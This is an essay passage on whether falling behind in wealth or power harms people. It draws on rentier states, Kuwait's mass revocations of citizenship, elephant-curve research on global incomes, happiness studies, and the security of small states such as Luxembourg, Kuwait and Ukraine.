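In *Position*, a 2026 paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez list Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty." They blame this on governments that have no incentive to look after their people, and expect AI to weaken the same incentive elsewhere.

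The claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. A UN commission for the region estimated in the early 2020s that roughly one in seven Saudis and one in ten Omanis fell below their national poverty lines, which are far above abject poverty. Some Saudis do live in very bad conditions, and the government publishes little about them, but life expectancy in both countries is close to 80. The claim did fit Venezuela in 2021, when a survey by Venezuelan universities found about three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty. However, Venezuela's economy collapsed under a government that had come to power through elections.

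Oman was once as poor as the paper describes. In 1970, three years after it began exporting oil, it had three schools and about ten kilometres of paved road. The sultan, Said bin Taimur, was hoarding the revenue and faced a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. His son Qaboos overthrew him that year with British help, then spent heavily on schools, clinics and roads, partly to win over the rebels, but kept absolute power. Omanis gained partly because their ruler needed the rebels to stop fighting, which suggests that people without votes may do well as long as they can still threaten their ruler.

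Equatorial Guinea shows that people with little political say can stay poor while their country grows rich. Foreign companies began pumping large amounts of oil there in the 1990s, and by 2008 its output per head was higher than that of some European countries. It had about as many citizens as Kuwait, so its president, Teodoro Obiang, could have made them comfortable. But a 2006 survey found more than three-quarters of them below the national poverty line. In 2014 his son, then a vice-president, agreed to give up a $30 million mansion in Malibu after the United States accused him of buying it with corrupt money. Freedom House gives Equatorial Guinea 0 out of 40 for political rights and Saudi Arabia 1, so the difference in their people's lives has some other cause.

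Norway was a democracy before it found oil. All adult men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913, and the first big discovery came in 1969. In 2024 the Norwegian state received about $11,000 per inhabitant from petroleum. The Saudi state's oil revenue was roughly the same per Saudi citizen, so the amount of money can't explain why Norwegians control their government and Saudis don't. Norway saves its oil income in a fund now worth around $350,000 per person, and parliament decides how much of the return to spend. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their government has never had the independence from its citizens that rentier-state theory describes.

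Norwegians and Saudis both live comfortably on oil. Norwegians who think their government is wasting the money can vote against it, and their newspapers can say so, while Saudis have to hope that the king and crown prince keep making good decisions.

### How secure the comfort is

The Saudi government has already changed the terms several times. It introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018. In 2020, when oil prices collapsed, it tripled the tax and withdrew a monthly cost-of-living allowance from state employees. Saudis had no vote on these changes, and paying tax brought them no new say, though the theory might lead one to expect that it would. Rich Saudis were no safer, as the crown prince detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel in November 2017 until most of them signed over assets. The government said it had recovered more than $100 billion from corruption.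 It held no public trials, so outsiders cannot check how much of the money was stolen.

Kuwait has gone further by revoking people's citizenship. The government began doing this in March 2024 and had revoked more than 12,000 people's citizenship by December. Emir Mishal al-Sabah had dissolved the assembly in February. Voters elected a new one in April, but he dissolved it in May before it had met, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

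An independent group that tracks Kuwait's official gazette had counted 71,059 withdrawals of citizenship by 15 April 2026, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. That is 4.6 per cent of the country's 1.545 million citizens. Withdrawals often extend to relatives who got their nationality through the person named, and an anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total might be 250,000 to 300,000, or 16 to 19 per cent of citizens. The government has stopped publishing totals, and its last, from August 2025, was close to 50,000.

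Kuwait has continued to publish lists of people losing their citizenship since then. In June 2026 the gazette named another 2,192 people (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). It named 415 more in October, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), and another 35 on 10 November (Arab Times, *35 Individuals Lose Kuwaiti Citizenship Under Article 11*, 2026). These three lists alone bring the count to about 73,700.

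### Who lost their citizenship

Kuwaiti officials say they are revoking the citizenship of people who forged documents or secretly hold a second nationality. Some citizenship files are fraudulent, and the ruling family helped to create the confusion over who is a citizen. In the 1960s and 1970s one of its members registered large numbers of Bedouin as original Kuwaitis to build a loyal bloc of voters, and the Bedouin share of the electorate rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975.

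But New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had acquired their nationality legally. The largest group are foreign women who married Kuwaitis, and many of these women had given up another nationality to qualify. Nearly 32,000 of them lost their citizenship in about two months from December 2024. Others are artists whom earlier governments honoured with citizenship, and adult children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers, most of them born in Kuwait. A few are relatives of the government's opponents. In May 2026 the authorities took nationality from the 70-year-old father of Fawaz Al-Kathiri, an exiled dissident, according to *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026), a report by the Gulf human-rights group GCHR.

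People who lose their Kuwaiti nationality can also lose their identity papers, passport, public-sector job and access to state services, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026). One mother whom New Lines Magazine interviewed depended on a state allowance for widows and housewives, and no longer knew how she would pay her rent. The government has offered certain women special residence status, limited civil rights and temporary passports, but Alsalem found that officials applied these measures only sporadically. Kuwait's delegation told the UN that people who could not recover an earlier nationality would keep basic services.

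They have almost nowhere to appeal. Since 13 April 2026, the law has treated decisions about nationality as acts of sovereignty that courts may not review (KPMG, 2026). The government set up a grievance committee in 2025, but Alsalem doubts its independence.

### What the assembly might have prevented

The assembly had not fully protected people either. Governments stripped some opponents of their citizenship while it was sitting, and when some members proposed in 2016 to give judges the power over withdrawals, a pressure group of established families helped defeat the idea. After 2024, withdrawals happened on a larger scale. Such a campaign would have been much harder for a government facing tens of thousands of angry voters and their relatives, and an assembly that could question ministers. Closing the assembly therefore seems to have removed the main obstacle, but the order of events doesn't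 prove that it made the withdrawals possible, because the emir may have acted against both the assembly and naturalised citizens out of hostility to them.

The government's need for people also seems to have affected its timing. It stopped publishing its weekly lists when Iranian missiles and drones began hitting Kuwait in February 2026, and resumed within days of the ceasefire with more than 2,000 names.

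In August 2026 a Kuwaiti decree took the vote from all naturalised citizens, who previously gained it after 30 years. IMI's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office* notes that the decree has no expiry date, although no election is in prospect and the suspension of parliament can last until May 2028. If elections resume, the people with most reason to oppose the withdrawals will be unable to take part.

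Most Kuwaitis have kept their nationality, salaries and houses. Some may even expect to benefit, since fewer citizens now share the oil money. Few criticise the campaign in public, perhaps because they approve, but a former member of parliament told New Lines Magazine that nobody dares to mention it. The risk of losing nationality is much greater for naturalised families than for those whose ancestors settled before 1920. Even so, a young man whose family had broken no rules told the magazine that he could wake up one day and no longer be Kuwaiti.

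The campaign has begun to make travel harder for the remaining citizens. New Zealand announced that from 12 November 2026 all Kuwaiti passport holders would need a visa for at least three months, because it was unsure whose citizenship was still valid, according to Legit.ng's *New Zealand Announces Visa-Free Entry Suspension for Citizens of 1 Country*. Only about 88 Kuwaitis a month had been visiting New Zealand, so the measure is unlikely to change the emir's mind.

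## Globalization and the lower middle class of rich countries

Since the late 1980s, poorer people in Western democracies have kept their votes, but hundreds of millions of people in Asia have begun to catch up with them in income. Most citizens of the Gulf monarchies are in almost the opposite position, with money but little political say. If relative decline is harmless, poorer Westerners have little to complain about as long as their own incomes rose. Since 2013, when Christoph Lakner and Branko Milanovic published a chart that commentators named the elephant curve, economists have argued over whether those incomes rose.

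### How the elephant curve works

Because no household survey covers the whole world, Lakner and Milanovic combined 565 national surveys from around 1988 to 2008 for *Global Income Distribution*, the paper behind the chart. They divided each country's population into ten equal groups by income and calculated the average income per person in each group. They converted these averages into 2005 dollars, adjusting for price differences between countries, and ranked all the groups together. In this ranking, a poor tenth of Germans might rank next to a rich tenth of Brazilians. They then compared the average income at each position in the 1988 ranking with the average at the same position in 2008.

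| Position in the world ranking | Income per person, 1988 | Income per person, 2008 | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th–60th percentile | $791 | $1,359 | $568 | 71.7% |
| 80th–90th percentile | $7,414 | $7,754 | $340 | 4.6% |
| Top 1 per cent | $38,964 | $64,213 | $25,249 | 64.8% |

On a graph of income growth across the world income distribution, the curve rises to a hump near the middle, falls almost to zero between the 80th and 85th percentiles and rises sharply at the far right, like an elephant with a raised trunk. World income per person grew by 24 per cent.

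In 1988, about 420 million people were between the 81st and 90th percentiles of world income, and about 365 million of them lived in rich or newly rich countries, mostly in the poorer halves of those countries' populations. A family of four in this group had just under $30,000 a year. The group's income was about nine times that of people just above the world median in 1988 and less than six times in 2008. The income of the top 1 per cent went from five times this group's to eight times. On these figures, the lower middle class of the rich world lost ground to people both below and above it.

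### Corrections to the low point

The curve compares positions in the income ranking, and the people in each position change over time. Suppose three households on a street earn $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, and two more move in that earn $20,000 each. Nobody's income has changed, but the middle income has fallen from $40,000 to $20,000.

The mix of people in the world income ranking also changed between 1988 and 2008, as Corlett (2016) points out in *Examining an elephant*, a report for the British think tank the Resolution Foundation. Poorer countries' populations grew faster than those of rich countries, which alone would have lowered income around the 75th percentile by about a quarter even if no group's income had changed. The countries in the data changed too, since surveys from several very poor ones were available only for 2008. When Corlett used the same 60 countries in both years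 and held each country's population at its 1988 level, incomes grew by at least 26 per cent in every part of the ranking except the very bottom.

Japan, the former Soviet satellites and the Baltic states pull the low point down further. In Japan's survey data, average real income fell by 24 per cent between 2002 and 2008, while the country's output per head rose by 8 per cent. Corlett suspects that the fall comes from combining two datasets that don't match. Incomes in countries such as Bulgaria and Latvia did collapse after 1988, but that was because communism ended, which has little to do with Chinese competition.

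Without these countries, average income in the remaining rich ones grew by 52 per cent over the twenty years, or about 2 per cent a year. It grew by 72 per cent for the richest twentieth of their combined population and by between 38 and 56 per cent for every other twentieth. None of these groups stagnated, although Corlett thinks the data exaggerate growth in Britain.

The United States did worse. Its average income grew by 41 per cent, but Corlett finds that incomes grew by only 20 to 30 per cent for the poorest six-tenths of Americans, against 68 per cent for the richest tenth. Lakner and Milanovic put growth for the poorer half below 20 per cent. In a different source, which covers working-age households and includes the years after the financial crisis, the poorer half gained only 8 per cent between 1986 and 2013, or about 0.3 per cent a year, while the richest tenth gained 50 per cent.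 Other measures of inflation would make these figures somewhat higher.

Economists have also followed the same groups, such as the poorest tenth of Italians, instead of the same positions in the global income distribution. Lakner and Milanovic found that this changed the curve's shape little, with the slowest growth around the 85th percentile. But Kharas and Seidel (2018), in *What's Happening to the World Income Distribution?*, used newer price data and the years 1993 to 2013, and their curve mostly slopes downward. People who were poorer in 1993 generally had faster growth, and the elephant's trunk disappears. The choice of years explains part of the difference, because their period ends soon after the financial crisis, when Europe was doing badly and Japan had been stagnant for two decades.

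Most people in rich countries therefore made real gains while declining in relative terms. The gains were sizeable in much of Western Europe but small for the poorer half of Americans, who also went through long stretches with no gain. "Stagnation" describes those stretches but not the full twenty years.

### Later curves

Asian incomes kept growing quickly after 2008, while growth slowed at the top of the world income ranking. In *Global income inequality*, an article for Social Europe, Milanovic reports that the richest 1 per cent of Americans lost almost a fifth of their income between 2008 and 2010 and didn't regain their 2007 level until 2015. People with low incomes in rich countries slipped down the ranking. The poorest tenth of Italians fell from the 73rd percentile in 1988 to the 56th two decades later, as large groups of urban Chinese overtook them.

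Milanovic calls this decline "positional" and adds that it need not involve any fall in real income. Descriptions of his work often omit that distinction. When Stone Center (2026), the New York research centre where he works, announced the American edition of his latest book, it listed "the decline of the middle class in the U.S." among the greatest changes in global incomes since the Industrial Revolution. Someone who read only that might think middle-class Americans had become poorer.

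Milanovic's published curve stops in 2018. He told the economist Paul Krugman, in a conversation Krugman published as *Global Inequality*, that he was still assembling the data for 2023. Economists usually summarise inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has it all. Milanovic wrote in his 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Great Convergence*, that the world's Gini index had fallen from about 70 around 2000 to about 60 two decades later.

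Estimates that include tax records are less encouraging, because surveys miss much of what the very rich earn. Alvaredo, Chancel and colleagues (2018), in *The Elephant Curve of Global Inequality and Growth*, combined tax data, surveys and national accounts for 1980 to 2016 and found modest growth above the median and very fast growth at the top. According to the American Economic Association's *The elephant curve* (2019), their figures imply that the richest 1 per cent captured more than twice as much of the growth as the poorest half of humanity. But the figures are for income before taxes and benefits, and Kharas and Seidel note that they rely on distribution data for only 53 countries, with 65 per cent of the world's people. The *World Inequality Report 2026*, which uses similar methods, estimates that the richest tenth of people receive about 53 per cent of world income and the poorest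 half about 8 per cent.

Relative decline can also cause absolute loss through prices. Milanovic told Fortune (2023) that falling global inequality would reduce the real incomes of poorer people in the West. His Foreign Affairs essay describes a German worker who can no longer afford four weeks in Thailand because so many newly rich people want to go there. Beaches and World Cup tickets are positional goods, so a German whose pay rises by 1 per cent a year may still be less able to afford them each year. But most people spend much more on food, clothes and medicine, and he can afford more of those.

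### Import competition and voting

*The Great Global Transformation* (Milanovic, 2025) argues that the rise of Asia displaced parts of the Western middle class from positions they had held for two centuries, and that their dissatisfaction upset politics at home. The timing fits, but many other things happened in the same years, so economists have looked for places where Chinese competition hit unusually hard.

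In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), the economists David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi measured how quickly Chinese imports grew in the industries that had employed each US area's workers at the start of the period. An area full of furniture factories was much more exposed than one that relied on hospitals and insurance. Imports could also rise because Americans wanted more furniture, so the researchers used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing capacity.

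Areas more exposed to Chinese import competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and moved toward the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Exposed places with a white majority tended to choose conservative Republicans, while exposed places where most people belonged to minorities tended to choose liberal Democrats. In a companion note on the 2016 election, the four economists estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese import competition had grown half as much. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have decided the election.

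The shift was sometimes to the left. Yi Che and colleagues found in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence U.S. Elections?* that counties exposed to trade with China moved toward the Democrats in congressional elections in the 2000s, when Democrats in Congress were more likely to vote for limits on imports. Voters may have backed whichever party offered them protection.

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig used a similar method for fifteen Western European countries between 1988 and 2007 in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018). They predicted each region's exposure to Chinese imports from the industries it had specialised in, and used Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the part caused by changes in China. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between regions), the vote for radical-right parties rose by nearly two percentage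 points more. Those parties averaged only about 5 per cent of the vote, so this was a large change for them, though it involved a small share of the electorate.

These studies are imperfect evidence about relative decline because the places they cover also suffered absolute harm. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, and wages and employment in the worst-hit areas stayed low for years afterwards. Someone who loses a factory job has a much stronger reason to be angry than a fall in the world ranking. Colantone and Stanig found that people whose own jobs were not exposed also changed their votes, but some of them, such as barbers whose customers had lost their jobs, were probably poorer too.

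A closer test is *Positional Deprivation and Support for Radical Right and Radical Left Parties* (2019), in which the political scientist Brian Burgoon and colleagues compared the income growth of each tenth of the population with that of the others in twenty European countries between 2002 and 2014. They found that people whose group lagged behind the national average were more likely to support radical right or radical left parties. People who lagged behind the richest tenth leaned to the radical left in particular. These findings are correlations, and lagging groups may also have had other grievances, such as insecure work. Milanovic told PBS about people who were dissatisfied with their economic position and also felt threatened by migration.

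Whatever their motives, these lower-middle-class voters could influence policy, unlike the Cherokee and the Ugandan Asians, because they still had votes that politicians wanted. Milanovic argues that populist parties often govern much like the parties they replace, but have forced the mainstream to accept tariffs, limits on immigration and a partial retreat from globalization.

The new policies didn't necessarily help them. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson, found that the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 neither raised nor lowered employment in the industries they protected, while other countries' retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Residents of areas that the tariffs protected still became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. Perhaps they valued a government that took their side, or perhaps they believed that the jobs would come.

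### Whether falling behind makes people unhappy

In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people care about how their income compares with other people's. If so, growth that raises everyone's income by the same proportion leaves them about as happy as before.

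Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the pattern in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). With data from many more countries, they found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at about the same rate within countries, between countries and over time. Doubling income is associated with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation in reported satisfaction. This leaves little room for comparisons with others to affect satisfaction. They accepted that the United States was an exception, because its reported happiness had not risen for decades. Easterlin replied in *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010) that satisfaction moves with income over a few years, as economies boom and slump, but not over ten years or more. Few countries have surveys that have asked the same question for long enough to settle the matter.

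The disagreement affects whether the poorer Americans in Corlett's data count as having gained or lost satisfaction. Stevenson and Wolfers' rate is 0.35 standard deviations of satisfaction for each unit of the logarithm of income. At that rate, if only her own income counts, a person whose income grew by 25 per cent became more satisfied by 0.35 × ln 1.25, or about 0.08 of a standard deviation. If only her income relative to the average counts, and the American average grew by 41 per cent, her satisfaction fell by 0.35 × (ln 1.41 − ln 1.25), or about 0.04. Both changes are small.

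Erzo Luttmer tried to measure the effect of other people's incomes directly in *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005). He matched about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, with average earnings in their local area. At a given income, people reported being less happy when their neighbours earned more, and a rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in their own. Because happy people might choose to live in cheaper places, Luttmer also predicted local earnings from national pay trends in local industries and occupations, and the result held. The effect was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours.

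Ricardo Perez-Truglia's *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020) examines what happened in Norway after newspapers put tax records online in 2001. The records had long been public but were awkward to consult, and after that, anyone could easily look up a neighbour or a colleague. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. Both gaps grew without any change in incomes, because people had learned where they stood or realised that others now knew.

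In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while other people earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would be poorer but earn more than others. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about weeks of holiday, so people care more about relative position for some things than for others. Answers to imaginary questions are weak evidence of what people would do with real money, and respondents may have doubted that prices could stay the same if everyone else were twice as rich.

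This research suggests that falling behind lowers well-being somewhat, mostly when the people pulling ahead are close by. In *Who Compares to Whom?* (2010), Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik found that Europeans most often said they compared their incomes with those of colleagues. A cleaner in Milan probably isn't troubled that an engineer in Shenzhen now earns more than she does. The widening gap between ordinary Americans and the richest tenth of Americans is more likely to hurt. But this research is about income, and people may not feel a loss of influence in the same way, because their share of influence is much harder to see than a colleague's new car.

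### Milanovic against Frankfurt

Harry Frankfurt held that a person who has enough has no reason to care that others have more. Stephens mentions in *Is Economic Inequality Immoral?* that Milanovic wrote a blog post disagreeing with an extract from *On Inequality* that Frankfurt published in 2015. Milanovic had already explained why he cared about relative income in *Why We All Care About Inequality* (2007), a reply to Martin Feldstein's view that only poverty matters. He argued that people see income both as a means of buying things and as a sign of how much society values them. Someone who learns that a colleague earns twice as much for the same work can still buy as much as before, but she now has reason to think that her employer values her less.

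What counts as enough may also depend on what other people have. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day labourer in Britain in his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Frankfurt could accept this and let the threshold rise as a society grows richer. His doctrine might then require a great deal of redistribution, which Stephens thinks it could do in any case. But if the threshold moves with other people's incomes, Frankfurt can no longer tell people to ignore what others have.

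Feldstein replies that such objections rest on envy. He called people who dislike a change that enriches the well-off and leaves nobody else poorer "spiteful egalitarians". A woman may feel worse when her neighbour wins the lottery and buys a new car, but he hasn't wronged her, and few people would want the government to take the car away. On this view, Luttmer's findings about neighbours show that falling behind can harm people without giving them grounds for complaint.

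Stephens suggests an awkward consequence for Frankfurt, who thinks that comparing incomes distracts people from what they really need. If growing inequality makes people compare, then reducing it would help them focus on those needs, as Frankfurt recommends. Stephens doesn't regard this as a compelling case for equal incomes, and it isn't one, but it can give someone who dislikes envy a reason to want smaller income gaps.

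The point about envy is a good answer to a Westerner who resents Asia's growth. A former furniture worker in North Carolina can't reasonably ask a Chinese farmer to stay poor so that she can keep her place in the world ranking, and the farmer's gain is probably much larger than her loss. But she may have a complaint against her own government. Economists usually defend free trade on the grounds that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, and Corlett's comparison of rich countries suggests that governments had considerable choice over how to share the gains. Yet the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports reached only a small part of them. Her complaint would be about compensation for a lost job, which she could ask for without comparing her income with anyone else's.

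## The security of small states

Some of the weakest countries are among the richest. Luxembourg has about 680,000 people, an army of roughly a thousand soldiers and one of the highest incomes per head in the world. Germany, next door, has more than 120 times as many people and could occupy it in a day, but few Luxembourgers worry about this. Small rich states are the best evidence that weakness can be harmless, because they have lived with it for decades.

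In 1867 Napoleon III of France tried to buy Luxembourg from the king of the Netherlands, and Prussia objected. The European powers ended the crisis by declaring Luxembourg neutral and jointly guaranteeing its neutrality. Within weeks the British foreign secretary told Parliament that a joint guarantee did not oblige Britain to act alone. Germany invaded in 1914 and again in 1940, and annexed the country in 1942. Luxembourg is hardly stronger relative to Germany now than it was then, so its own strength can't explain why it is safe today.

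### How often states disappear

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) examines why some states survive and others don't. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, about three-quarters of them violently. Until the end of the Second World War, a state died every three years on average, in a world with about a third as many states as today. The same rate per state would now mean about one death a year. After 1945, violent state death almost stopped.

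Fazal also found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This supports the view that losing relative influence is harmless, since weak states should have died far more often than strong ones if relative power alone decided survival.

Location mattered more, and the states most at risk were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer alone, because it keeps the other's army at a distance. But neither can rely on the other's promise to do the same (a commitment problem), and the one that waits may find an enemy on its border, so both have a reason to move first. Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, which divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

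In *State Death*, Fazal credits the change after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) trace the norm to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as a tool of policy, and to the United Nations Charter. The norm's effect is hard to separate from those of other changes in the same period, such as nuclear weapons and the growth of trade, which also made conquest riskier or less profitable.

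The norm may also cover less than it seems to. Dan Altman's *Evolution of territorial conquest after 1945* shows that governments mostly stopped trying to conquer whole countries but went on seizing parts of them. They increasingly chose small areas with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the victim was less likely to fight. A state can also survive but give up a good deal of its independence. Finland turned down Marshall Plan aid in 1947 to avoid angering the Soviet Union, but it kept its elections and later grew rich.

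### What keeps a small state safe

A much stronger state can protect a small one, but only for as long as it has reason to. Luxembourg gave up neutrality after the Second World War and in 1949 helped to found NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The United States didn't need Luxembourg's thousand soldiers, but it wanted to keep the Soviet Union from taking Western Europe piece by piece.

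Small states also benefit from rules that larger states want for themselves. Many African governments inherited borders that cut across ethnic groups, and any of them might have gained from redrawing a border. In 1964 most of them agreed to respect the borders they had at independence, because a successful claim against a neighbour would have encouraged claims against themselves. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, defends such rules even when its friends break them. In 1983 it voted at the United Nations to condemn the American invasion of Grenada, though it wanted the United States to stay involved in Asia.

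Singapore is also useful to larger countries, whose ships refuel there and whose companies use its banks, refineries and courts. An invader could capture the cranes and office towers, but many of the firms and skilled people would leave, taking much of the income with them. Saumitra Jha found that trading minorities in Indian ports were safer when others couldn't seize what they offered, and much of Singapore's wealth is similarly hard to seize. Singapore also relies on its military. It has conscripted young men since 1967 and spends about 3 per cent of its output on defence.

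### When to refuse a profitable deal

If security depends on relative power, a country might be wise to refuse an agreement that makes it richer but enriches a rival more. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that governments do refuse such deals, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the state cares about the gap. *k* is usually larger when the partner is an enemy than when it is an ally.

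Suppose a trade agreement would bring a country 10 and its rival 30, and the country values the agreement at its own gain minus *k* times the rival's extra gain. If *k* is 0.2, the country values the agreement at 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 and signs. If *k* is 0.6, it values the agreement at 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 and refuses, even though the agreement would have made it richer.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this reasoning is strong only when there are just two states. In a simplified version of his argument, ten equally powerful countries each compare themselves with the average of the other nine. If the rival gains 30 and the other eight gain nothing, the nine gain 3.3 on average. The country that gains 10 is ahead of that average, and with *k* at 0.6 it now values the agreement at about 14. If it refuses while other pairs of countries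 sign agreements, it falls behind all of them.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) assumes that states care only about their own wealth, and shows that a rival's larger gain still matters to them if the rival could later use it to take some of that wealth by force. The table applies this result to the model of the prince and the merchant family. The agreement makes the country richer, but it also raises the rival's chance of winning a war.

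| | No agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Country's wealth | 100 | 120 |
| Rival's chance of winning a war | 50% | 60% |
| Country can keep, if an attack costs the rival 20 | 70 | 68 |
| Country can keep, if an attack costs the rival 100 | 100 | 120 |

If an attack would cost the rival 20, the agreement adds 20 to the country's wealth but lets the rival demand 22 more, so the country should refuse. If an attack would cost the rival 100, the rival can't profit from attacking with or without the agreement, so the country should sign no matter how much more the rival earns. France and Germany therefore have little reason to worry about each other's gains from trade, while two hostile neighbours with weak defences may have good reason to.

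Growth in a much stronger country can't make a very weak country's military prospects much worse. Luxembourg, for example, would lose a war with Germany whatever happened to either economy. It therefore has almost nothing to lose by trading with Germany, provided an attack would still do Germany serious harm. That depends mostly on how other countries would respond.

### Kuwait in 1990

Iraq tested that response on 2 August 1990, when it invaded Kuwait. Kuwait had lent Iraq some $14 billion during the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, and Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, wanted the debt cancelled. He also accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil by pumping too much. His army took the country in about two days, and by the end of the month he had declared it a province of Iraq. Kuwait's loans hadn't protected it and had given him one more reason to attack.

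The UN Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, imposed sanctions within a week and authorised force in November. More than thirty countries joined a coalition under American command, which drove the Iraqis out by the end of February 1991.

The coalition had reasons beyond sympathy for Kuwait. With Kuwait's oil, Iraq would have controlled about a fifth of the world's known reserves, and its army stood on the border of Saudi Arabia, which held another quarter. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier and could have vetoed the use of force, but the Cold War was ending and it voted in favor. Iraq had also broken a rule that nearly every government wanted to keep, by trying to abolish a member of the United Nations.

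Money helped too. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, and other governments paid some $54 billion of that. Kuwait paid about $16 billion, which it could afford because it had invested much of its oil income abroad, where Iraq couldn't reach it.

The rule against conquest did not protect the people of East Timor. Indonesia invaded their poor territory in December 1975, nine days after its main party had declared independence from Portugal. The Security Council called on Indonesia to withdraw, but the United States kept supplying weapons to Indonesia, an important anti-communist partner. At least 100,000 Timorese died from violence, hunger and disease before the occupation ended in 1999.

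Kuwait's rescue fits the view that small states can be safe, but it depended on oil, savings held abroad and a favorable moment in world politics. It also took seven months. About 600 Kuwaitis and other residents disappeared during the occupation, and Kuwait has relied on American troops ever since.

### Ukraine and the assurances of 1994

Fazal (2022) points out in *The Return of Conquest?* that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was the last attempt to conquer an entire recognised country until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine isn't small and was never rich, but it is a good test of stronger states' promises because it gave up something valuable in return for them.

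When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Russia controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not fire the missiles, though it might have gained control of them with time and money. According to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022), Ukraine asked for compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling missiles, and assurances about its security. Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for the uranium, and the United States agreed to help pay for the dismantling.

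The assurances came in the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), which Russia, the United States, Britain and Ukraine signed in Budapest on 5 December. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum* lists what the three nuclear powers promised:

- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- not to use force against Ukraine, and never to use nuclear weapons against it
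- not to put economic pressure on it
- to turn to the United Nations if Ukraine became a victim of aggression
- to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments

None of the signatories promised to defend Ukraine. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* notes that the word "assurances" appears only in the title and that the text has no mechanism for triggering help. The signatories' parliaments never had to ratify the memorandum. Its clause on the United Nations arguably covers only attacks with nuclear weapons, and in any case Russia can veto any Security Council proposal.

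Russia and the United States largely kept the promises they had to carry out right away, and by 1996 the last warheads had gone to Russia. But Russia broke its lasting promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum provided for, but the Russian foreign minister didn't attend. He later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. In October 2014, Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations, almost twenty years after signing it.

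The United States and Britain responded to the seizure of Crimea with sanctions. After the full invasion in 2022, they and other governments also sent weapons and money worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but no troops to fight. Ukraine survived as a state, though by 2025 Russia held about a fifth of its territory. This fits Fazal's work. Before the invasion, she described Ukraine in E-International Relations' *Interview* as a possible buffer state between NATO and Russia, and partial conquest is the kind of conquest that has remained common since 1945.

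Nobody can know whether Ukraine would have prevented the war with Russia by keeping the nuclear weapons on its territory. Trying to keep them might have brought sanctions while its economy was collapsing, or an earlier Russian attack. But the governments that wanted Ukraine to disarm had much more reason to make promises before the warheads left than to run risks for Ukraine afterwards. The Cherokee had found their treaties with the United States just as hard to enforce as Ukraine found these promises.

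### Denmark, Greenland and a protector's demands

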